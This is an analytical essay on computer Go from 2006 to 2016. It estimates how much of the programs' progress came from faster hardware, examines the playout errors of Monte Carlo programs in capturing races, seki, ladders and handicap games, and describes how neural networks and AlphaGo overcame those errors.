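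In self-play on 19×19, 32 machines running MoGo beat one machine in 95% of games, a gain of about 515 Elo, or 103 per doubling. On 9×9 they won 76%, or 40 Elo per doubling, and going from 16 machines to 32 made no measurable difference. Against Fuego on 19×19, Pachi gained only 200 Elo by going from 2 machines to 64, or 40 per doubling. Part of the shortfall from MoGo's 103 comes from diminishing returns, since even on a single machine Pachi gained only about 50 Elo per doubling at such high playout counts.

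### The hardware share of the rise

Going from one core in 2006 to the 26 cores that Zen used in 2011 is 4.7 doublings of computing power. If each core was also twice as fast, which is probably generous, the total is roughly 5.7 doublings. A few cores more or fewer hardly matter, as 22 cores would give 5.5.

At 100 Elo per doubling, this is a gain of 570 Elo. The total rise was ten to twelve stones, or 1,500 to 1,800 Elo at the 150 points per rank found earlier for GNU Go, Pachi and Crazy Stone. The table shows the result for three values of Elo per doubling, all from Pachi's games against Fuego.

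| Elo per doubling | Where Pachi gained this much | Gain from 5.7 doublings | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 million playouts per move | 285 | 16–19% |
| 100 | equal time with Fuego | 570 | 32–38% |
| 150 | from one core to two | 855 | 48–57% |

The middle row, about a third or nearly four stones, is the most reasonable of the three. Even that is probably an upper bound on what hardware gained Zen against people:

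- Zen's 26 cores were spread over six PCs, so it lost some of their power to the slow network.
- Coulom guessed that a doubling was worth less against people than the 100 Elo he measured against programs. He sometimes measured a 100-point improvement against other programs and saw almost no change in Crazy Stone's results on KGS.
- Successive doublings gain less, so the later ones were probably worth under 100 Elo.

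The bound isn't strict, because the first few doublings from a 2006 processor may have gained more than 100 Elo each.

The answer depends most on the conversion from Elo to stones. In Pachi's games against Fuego, one extra handicap stone was worth only about 70 Elo. By that figure, 570 Elo is eight stones, or most of the rise. But Pachi's record against people implies far more Elo per stone. Baudiš and Gailly report that Pachi held a solid 1 dan on KGS with one quad-core PC, and 3 dan with 64 machines running 22 threads each. By the gains measured against Fuego, the cluster should have been 400 to 500 Elo stronger than the PC, or six to seven stones at 70 Elo each, but it ranked only two higher. That implies 200 to 250 Elo per KGS rank, close to the 230 that Coulom gave for players around 5 dan. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper on attacks against much later programs,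 cites newer figures for Pachi of 2 dan on a six-core PC and 3 to 4 dan on the cluster, a difference of one or two ranks.

Laskos's estimate is lower than any in the table, but it depends on Coulom's guess about a computer that nobody had. Coulom had said that even a million-fold speedup would not make up the five stones by which Crazy Stone trailed professionals. A million-fold speedup is about 20 doublings, so Laskos reasoned that going from one core to 24 was worth a little less than one KGS stone.

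Other studies attribute more of the progress to hardware. Grace concluded that it could account for around half of all progress in Go over three decades. But the curves she used come from Monte Carlo programs, and the older programs gained much less from faster processors. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo in Go, or 74 per doubling. That would put hardware's share of the 2006–2012 rise at 23% to 28%. They also report that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the variation in performance across Go, chess and three other fields. Those percentages are not directly comparable with a share of the rise, because computers and programs improved together and a correlation with computing power therefore includes some of the programmers' work.

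### Programs on ordinary computers

In a May 2008 message quoted by Wegner (2008), in *Parallel algorithms*, MoGo's co-author Olivier Teytaud put the program between 1 kyu and 1 dan on KGS when it ran on 64 quad-core machines. Three years later, Pachi was 1 dan on a single quad-core machine. Faster cores can explain only a small part of this 64-fold reduction in the number of machines.

Results from the 2009 Computer Olympiad support the same conclusion. Zen ran on a single four-core machine and beat both Fuego, which ran on ten eight-core machines, and MoGo, which ran on twenty 32-core machines.

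Playout counts from 2013 give a more direct estimate. Aya reached 1 dan on KGS with 2,500 playouts per move. In 2007 Crazy Stone ran about 3,700 playouts per second on the full board. If Aya's playouts took ten times as long, a 2007 computer would have finished 2,500 in about seven seconds. Aya would then have been about seven ranks stronger than the best programs of 2006 on nearly the same hardware. That leaves three to five of the ten to twelve stones to be explained by faster computers and by whatever Zen did better than Aya, which agrees with the estimate of at most four.

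None of these checks is a controlled experiment, such as running the same version of Zen or Crazy Stone on KGS with one core and then with 24. When Laskos asked how many ranks the extra cores added, Coulom answered that he didn't know what Crazy Stone's rank would be on one core.

A single percentage also leaves out how hardware and method depended on each other. Zen would probably have been up to four stones weaker on a single 2006 core, but Zen's hardware would have done little for GNU Go, whose method could not make much use of faster computers.

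### The programmers

There is no good count of how many people were writing Go programs before and after 2006. computer-go.info describes the early programs as the work of a few amateurs and says that growing numbers of programmers worked on Go full time from about 1990, increasingly in teams. That growth started long before the programs suddenly improved, so it doesn't explain the timing of the improvement.

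Tournament entries show no lasting increase either. The full-board event at the Computer Olympiad had only two more entrants in 2011 than in 2006. Other events were larger, but they are hard to compare because they were open to different people.

Small groups wrote the programs. Grace lists nine programs by individuals or pairs, including Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi, Aya, Leela and Many Faces. University groups wrote another five, among them MoGo and Fuego. GNU Go had thirty volunteers, but by 2009 it was weaker than all the leading Monte Carlo programs. The new programs could also be shorter. Pachi has about 17,000 lines of code, a little over half as many as Many Faces' playing code had in 1993.

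Pachi was a small program, but it took a lot of work. Baudiš and Gailly tuned more than 80 settings, and at most one experiment in ten made it stronger. Gains also shrank as other parts of the program improved. Multiple virtual losses and a related method for clusters each added about 30 Elo at first, but later added less than 10 Elo combined.

Developers had to run thousands of games to detect an improvement of 10 or 20 Elo, and a faster computer let them test more ideas. So some of the gain credited to better programs also came from faster computers.

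### Papers, open code and shared tests

Small groups could progress quickly because they published their methods. The MoGo team adopted the UCT rule the same year Kocsis and Szepesvári published it. According to Gelly and colleagues, MoGo's 9×9 rating on CGOS rose from 1650 in July 2006 to 1920 in early August, when it became the top program on the server. The team then published its playout rules and RAVE, and Coulom published his move patterns. Zen and Pachi came later, so their developers did not have to discover these methods themselves.

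Pachi was a newcomer that reused much from earlier programs. Its playouts follow MoGo's rules, its tree search uses RAVE, and its method for sharing a tree without locks comes from Fuego. Baudiš and Gailly also thank the developers of GNU Go and Libego, another open-source program, for ideas and programming tricks. They released Pachi under a free licence, and its website encourages other researchers to build on the code.

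Open code also let outsiders run experiments. Baudiš and Gailly could test Pachi against Fuego because anyone could download Fuego, and they urged other teams to use both programs as test opponents instead of reporting self-play. *Performance analysis of a 240 thread tournament level MCTS Go program* (2014) describes another group's tests of Fuego on a processor with 240 threads.

With CGOS, a programmer working alone could find out within days whether a change had helped. Members of the mailing list shared results too small or too recent for a paper, such as Coulom's measurements of search without locks. They also lent their computers for Dailey's study. CGOS stopped in 2012 and did not return until after 2015, according to *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020).

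It is harder to say how many stones Go programs gained from shared code and ideas. Zen, Crazy Stone and Many Faces kept their code private and were usually stronger than the open programs, so published ideas probably mattered more than published code, at least among the strongest programs. Grace looked for a similar effect of sharing in chess. Houdini's developer said that the program, then the top-rated one, owed much of its strength to two open-source programs, but Grace found that chess ratings in general had not recently risen faster. For Go, there are no records of how many hours people worked or which ideas they took from each other. The sharing also began at about the same time as Monte Carlo tree search, which makes their effects hard to separate.

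## What limited the programs after 2012

In March 2012, Zen beat Takemiya after receiving a four-stone handicap, which turned out to be close to the limit for programs of its kind. At the end of 2015, professionals were still giving the best programs about four stones. By then researchers had worked out in some detail which positions the programs misjudged and why.

### Results from 2013 to 2015

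The table gives every game at four or five stones between a program and a single professional in computer-go.info's list for these three years.

| Year | Professional | Program | Handicap | Won by programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Yoshio Ishida 9p | Crazy Stone, Zen | 4 stones | 1 of 2 |
| 2013 | Ping-Chiang Chou 5p | not clear | 4 and 5 | 0 of 2 |
| 2014 | Norimoto Yoda 9p | Crazy Stone, Zen | 4 | 1 of 2 |
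| 2015 | Chikun Cho 9p | DolBaram | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| 2015 | Ping-Chiang Chou 6p | Zen | 4 and 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 2015 | Hajin Lee 3p | Aya | 5 | 1 of 1 |
| 2015 | three professionals, 1p to 9p | Zen | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 2015 | the same three | Aya | 5 | 2 of 3 |
| 2015 | Lian Xiao 7p | DolBaram | 4 and 5 | 0 of 2 |

Programs won eight of these 19 games, compared with nine of 14 in 2011 and 2012. The samples are too small and the opponents too varied to show that programs got worse, but there is no sign of improvement. Programs lost both of their three-stone games against professionals. In DolBaram's match against Lian Xiao, the handicap rose by a stone after each of its losses, and DolBaram first won at six stones.

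Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, in matches that gave each player an hour plus overtime. If the programs had been as strong as he was, he would have had about a one in ten chance of winning both matches by 3–1 or better. They were probably a little weaker than a European 6 dan at this speed, three years after Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games on KGS.

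Each doubling of playouts added about 50 Elo, so faster computers should have added only a fraction of a rank in these years. Closing the rest of the gap would have required fixing errors that more playouts corrected very slowly or not at all.

### Capturing races and seki

Suppose in a semeai (a capturing race) White needs five moves to capture Black's group, Black needs six to capture White's, and Black moves first. White wins by one move, and a dan player can count this at a glance.

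Random playouts treat a settled capturing race (semeai) as nearly even. If White needs five moves to win the race and Black needs six, and each move is equally likely to be White's or Black's, White finishes first only when it makes at least five of the first ten moves, which happens 62% of the time. If White needs ten moves and Black eleven, White finishes first 59% of the time. Rimmel and colleagues write that real programs may also give each side about a 50% chance in a race that one of them has clearly won. They reproduce a position from Coulom with a map of who owns each point at the end of the playouts. The map marks the upper left as Black's, although Black's group there is dead.

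*Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010* (Müller, 2010) gives the most detailed account of such errors in actual games. An experimental version of Fuego played at the competition on an IBM machine with 56 cores. In a 13×13 game against Shang-Rong Tsai, an amateur 6 dan, Fuego was hopelessly behind after move 117. Müller counts about 26½ points for White, including komi, and 18 for Fuego. After more than 3 million playouts, Fuego's search still estimated its chance of winning at 60%.

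Müller then looked at who owned each point at the end of the playouts, on a scale from +1 (always Black, Fuego's colour) to −1 (always White). White had won a semeai in the top left, so the value there should have been −1, but it was about −0.2. Some white stones in the bottom left were completely safe, but their value was +0.25, which means Black captured them in more than 60% of the playouts.

Müller repeated the measurement with 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million playouts. The estimate for the top-left fight moved towards the correct value, but the estimate for the bottom-left stones did not improve, even at 10 million. The tree seldom reached these fights, so the estimates depended on the playouts, which made the same mistake every time.

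In one playout, Fuego's rules for answering atari and its 3×3 patterns chose some sensible local replies. Between those replies, White made random moves that reduced its own eye space, twice in the same group, and the group died. The playout resolved several similar fights correctly but reversed the outcome of two others, which was enough to turn Black's lost game into a win.

Seki caused similar problems. In a 9×9 game against the professional Ping-Chiang Chou, Fuego attacked a white group that then lived in seki. Fuego's estimated chance of winning had hovered around 50% even though its position was lost, and it rose after White lived, so Müller had to resign manually.

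### Ladders and other narrow sequences

Baier's thesis on Monte Carlo Go lists "Narrow Sequences" among the method's deficiencies. In these sequences, each player has only one good move at each turn. In a ladder, for example, the defender extends out of atari, and the attacker must give atari again from the correct one of two sides. Under MoGo's playout rules, the defender always extends, but the attacker's choice is partly random. If the attacker picks the correct side half the time, a playout completes a ladder of 17 attacking moves about once in 131,000 attempts.

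Playouts almost never follow a ladder as far as the distant stones that decide whether it works, so ladders that succeed and ladders that fail get nearly the same score. In September 2008, in one of its two seven-stone losses to Myungwan Kim, MoGo chased a ladder for about 35 moves. Its tree would have had to grow 35 levels deep along that line to reveal the mistake beforehand.

A separate search solves a ladder easily, because each player has at most a couple of moves to consider. Even AlphaGo's designers ran a small ladder search and fed the result into the program's neural networks.

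Other narrow sequences have no such simple solution. In Barcelona, Fuego was playing White on the 9×9 board and had a winning position against Chun-Hsun Chou. At move 36 Chou knew he was losing and thought for a long time about how to set a trap. Fuego fell into it at move 40. The fight involved a ko, a shape in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone but must play elsewhere before recapturing. Fuego could have won by connecting its stone, but it chose a line that led to a different ko, which it lost.

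Fuego's estimates show how long the mistake stayed hidden. At move 46, after 10 million playouts, Fuego still estimated its chance of winning at 67%. Until move 50, every main line in its search gave White a key point. Chou took that point with move 51, and the estimate dropped to 45%. Five moves later it was back at 56%, although Fuego had lost the race.

The search could also go deep without following the line that decided the fight, because the tree grew deep wherever it had playouts. In Fuego's only win of the event, its main line was at one point 63 moves long, but according to Müller only the first few moves made sense.

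### Several fights at once

Playout errors in separate fights add up in the attacker's favour. Suppose White has two safe groups and wins if both live, while Black wins if either dies. White can answer any attack, so Black's true chance of winning is zero. If each group survives in 70% of the playouts, and the two results are independent, both survive in only 49%, so Black's estimated chance is 51%.

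| Share of playouts in which one safe group survives | Black's estimate, one group | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| 70% | 30% | 51% | 66% |

In both of Fuego's 9×9 losses with Black in Barcelona, White had two living groups by about move 10. Fuego's estimate stayed close to even for another 20 or 30 moves, so nothing prompted the program to look for anything better. Müller concluded that many slightly wrong values combine into a large bias, which causes the program to be "overoptimistic and lose without a fight".

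The tree can correct the evaluation of one such fight by finding the defender's replies, but with several fights it has to do this for all of them along the same line. If each fight takes ten moves to settle, the tree must be 20 moves deep for two fights and 30 for three. The attacker can also switch between fights, so with five exchanges in each, there are 252 possible orders for two fights and about 757,000 for three. Many strong programs recognised when different orders led to the same position, which saved a lot of this work but did not shorten the lines.

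Müller and Shih-Chieh Huang, the author of Erica, built a set of test positions to measure these failures, which Huang announced on the programmers' mailing list in May 2012. It had 20 positions with a seki and 15 with two safe groups, all on the 9×9 board. Fuego, Pachi, Many Faces and GNU Go "all failed in many cases". The result is more telling on a small board, where a program can run far more playouts for each legal move than on 19×19. GNU Go did not use Monte Carlo tree search, so the positions were hard for the older kind of program too.

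The full study, *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, appeared in 2013, and Näf has put its positions online in *MctsGoLimitsTestData*. Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs. A few of the strongest already solved most of the positions by using better playouts. Whole-board search had difficulty solving them. This agrees with Müller's measurements in Barcelona, where a thousandfold increase in playouts fixed the errors in one fight but did not reduce those in another.

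Graf, Schaefers and Platzner, in *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go*, used five of the two-safe-groups positions to look at the spread of playout scores as well as their average. In one position, White should win two semeais, one in the upper right and one in the lower right. Each semeai has two possible results, so there are four possible outcomes, and the scores of 128,000 playouts by their program Gomorra formed four clusters. Only the leftmost cluster, in which White won both semeais, was correct, but Gomorra based its estimate on all four and rated Black as winning.

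Gomorra rated Black the favourite in all five positions, and Graf and colleagues counted all five as errors. The second position later turned out to be flawed because Black can win by killing one of the white groups, so Gomorra was wrong in four of the five.

Human opponents could bring about such positions deliberately or by instinct. At the 2012 European Go Congress, Alex Ketelaars, a 1 dan, beat Pachi on 13×13 by starting several semeais. Pachi lost only one other game there. When Graf and colleagues ran Gomorra on a position from Ketelaars's game, its playouts often failed to give White a corner that clearly belonged to White.

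### Loose play in handicap games

Baier's list also includes "Handicaps". A program that maximises its chance of winning gains little from a larger margin. When a handicap puts it far ahead, nearly every move wins most of the playouts, so the win rates barely distinguish good moves from bad ones.

A rough calculation suggests that a large lead makes a good move much harder for playouts to detect. If playout scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 45 points, as Bouzy and Helmstetter measured for random games on 9×9, a move that gains five points in an even position raises the win rate from 50% to about 54.4%. With a lead of nine handicap stones, worth about 119 points at 14 points for a full move, the same gain raises the win rate from 99.6% to 99.7%. The random error is smaller near 100% too, but the program still needs more than twenty times as many playouts to detect the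 difference.

Giving away points is harmless if the program is really ahead. Against a professional, the program gave them away for a hundred moves or more while its estimated chance of winning stayed high, and by the middle game the result could depend on one fight that the playouts misjudged. When a program is far behind, nearly every move loses, and it may choose moves that work only if the opponent blunders.

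One remedy for one-sided games was dynamic komi. The program searches with a komi larger or smaller than the real one, so that its playouts come out close to even and it can compare moves again. As the game goes on, it moves this false komi back towards the real one. *MCTS with Information Sharing*, Baudiš's thesis on Pachi, includes dynamic komi among the methods that made the program stronger against other programs. But dynamic komi uses the same playouts, so it does not correct the program's misjudgment of a group.

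### Why programmers left known faults in place

By 2010 the programmers knew most of these weaknesses well. Rimmel and colleagues attributed the programs' seven-stone losses of 2009 to weaknesses that were "clearly understood (but not solved)". Müller wrote that on larger boards Fuego built influence but took too little territory, attacked groups that looked weak but were safe, and defended its large frameworks inconsistently.

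Fixing one fault usually made a program weaker elsewhere. Müller had long ago written a change that greatly improved Fuego's play in seki, but he left it out because it made the program slightly weaker overall. Most games contain no important seki, while any extra check slows down every playout or alters its balance between the two sides.

Programmers also tried to make the search identify which parts of the board mattered. In 2009 Coulom proposed a measure called criticality, which is high for a point if the player who owns it at the end of a playout usually wins that playout. Rimmel and colleagues call criticality and its variants the only available tool for detecting semeais (capturing races). Zen's author tried it without success, and it helped very little in MoGo, perhaps because it overlapped with RAVE, but Baudiš found a benefit in Pachi. Graf and colleagues could locate both races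 in their test positions, but they had not yet used the method to choose moves, and they expected a large improvement only from using it inside the playouts.

Playouts were the hardest place to add knowledge, because they have to stay fast and balanced. Müller noted that Zen's playouts were much better informed than Fuego's, which probably explains part of Zen's lead. He found such hand-engineering unsatisfying as research and wanted a more general approach.

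### Neural networks

The general approach came from neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that training tunes on examples. The networks for Go took the whole board as input and passed it through a series of layers. Each layer combined information from neighbouring points, so after a dozen layers the output could depend on stones far apart.

In 2014 Chris Maddison, Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver trained a 12-layer network to predict the moves of strong players. According to Chess Programming Wiki, it beat GNU Go in 97% of games. It also matched a strong Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move. The network did no search, whereas Coulom's patterns had played terribly without search.

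AlphaGo combined two kinds of network with Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network gave each legal move a probability. Its first choice matched a strong human player's move 57% of the time, against 34.9% for Coulom's patterns. A value network estimated the winner directly from a position. It learned from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that a version of the policy network had played against itself and labelled with that game's result.

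AlphaGo's search kept the four steps of the earlier programs. In each position, it chose the move whose average value plus a bonus was highest. The bonus was proportional to the policy network's probability for the move and shrank as the move received more visits. At a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. When it gave the strongest three a four-stone handicap, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Professionals had been giving the same programs four stones since 2012. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

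Silver and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaGo and rated each version on the same scale as the older programs. Crazy Stone was rated 1929 and Pachi 1298. All versions in the table ran on a single machine.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Tree search with playouts, no networks | 1457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Tree search with value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Tree search with both networks, no playouts | 2177 |
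| Tree search with policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Tree search with both networks and playouts | 2890 |

The networks added more than 1,400 points to the same basic search. The information the search used had therefore limited the older programs more than the search method had. With both networks and no playouts, AlphaGo was stronger than Crazy Stone.

Adding the policy network to playouts alone gained 959 points, while adding the value network gained 620. This is unexpected if the main problem was misjudged positions, because the value network should then have helped more. But choosing moves well also improves evaluation. The search reaches the end of a fight sooner when it spends its playouts on the few replies that matter, as a ladder or a semeai requires. Search also remained valuable, raising the policy network's rating from 1517 to 2890.

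These ratings don't show how well AlphaGo judged semeais and safe groups, but its training suggests why it should do better. In self-play games by a strong policy, safe groups usually live, so the value network learns to rate them as safe, whereas a random playout kills them a third of the time. Some weakness remained. In the game that Lee won, AlphaGo went wrong at move 79 in a complicated fight, and its estimated chance of winning did not fall until about move 87. The attacks on later programs in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also won by making the programs misjudge whether a large group was safe.

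Other programs improved rapidly once they used networks. Darkforest, written by one or two researchers at Facebook, gained two or three ranks in a few months and held a solid 5 dan on KGS with tree search. In January 2016 a version of Zen that reportedly used a network briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, its first clear advance on its 2012 rank. That March Zen beat the 9 dan Koichi Kobayashi with three handicap stones, and by the summer it had beaten another 9 dan with two. It won that year's German challenge match 3–1 against the 6 dan Lukas Krämer. Later in 2016 it won one of three even games against Chikun Cho.

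The hardware differed greatly between these games. When Zen lost to Chun-Hsun Chou with two stones in August, it had no graphics processor or value network. Against Cho it had four graphics processors. According to computer-go.info, AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors against Fan, no more than Pachi's cluster had years earlier. AlphaGo's new resources were the graphics processors that ran its networks and the computing time spent training them. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project. But Darkforest and Zen improved by several ranks with tiny teams, so much of the rise came from the method.

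### Forecasts

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in about four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, one year later than Yamashita predicted.

The prediction was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Zen held 5 dan in fast games in June 2011, and the leading programs had been gaining 1 to 1.5 ranks a year. At that pace, they would have reached 9 to 11 dan in four more years, around the level of the best professionals.

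Yamashita's predicted date was nearly right, but the trend he based it on did not continue. Programs stayed at about 6 dan from 2012 until late 2015, then jumped to the top level with a method that was not part of the 2011 trend. If he had repeated the calculation in mid-2015, when programs had gained five ranks in the six years since 2009, he would have predicted that the remaining three ranks would take until about 2019. His success is therefore weak evidence that a trend line can predict such a date.

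Other forecasts were too pessimistic. Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, looked back at a May 2014 *Wired* article in which Coulom guessed that beating the best players without a handicap might take another ten years. Crazy Stone had beaten Yoda with a four-stone handicap that March. Progress over the previous two years had been close to zero, and at that pace ten years looked, if anything, optimistic for making up four stones. Coulom was also judging from the methods he knew, and the first strong results with neural networks came later that year.

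Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, was less cautious. Early in 2015 he predicted that programs would reach superhuman strength at Go within five years. Around the same time, researchers at a meeting on AI for games generally thought that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. This view came closest to what happened, because it allowed for someone putting far more people and computing power into the problem than the small groups of the previous decade had.

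As late as 2015, Müller gave a talk titled "Computer Go Research: The Challenges Ahead". At the same conference, three professionals gave the programs Zen, Aya and CGI handicaps of four to six stones, and the programs won four of the nine games. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without a handicap that October.
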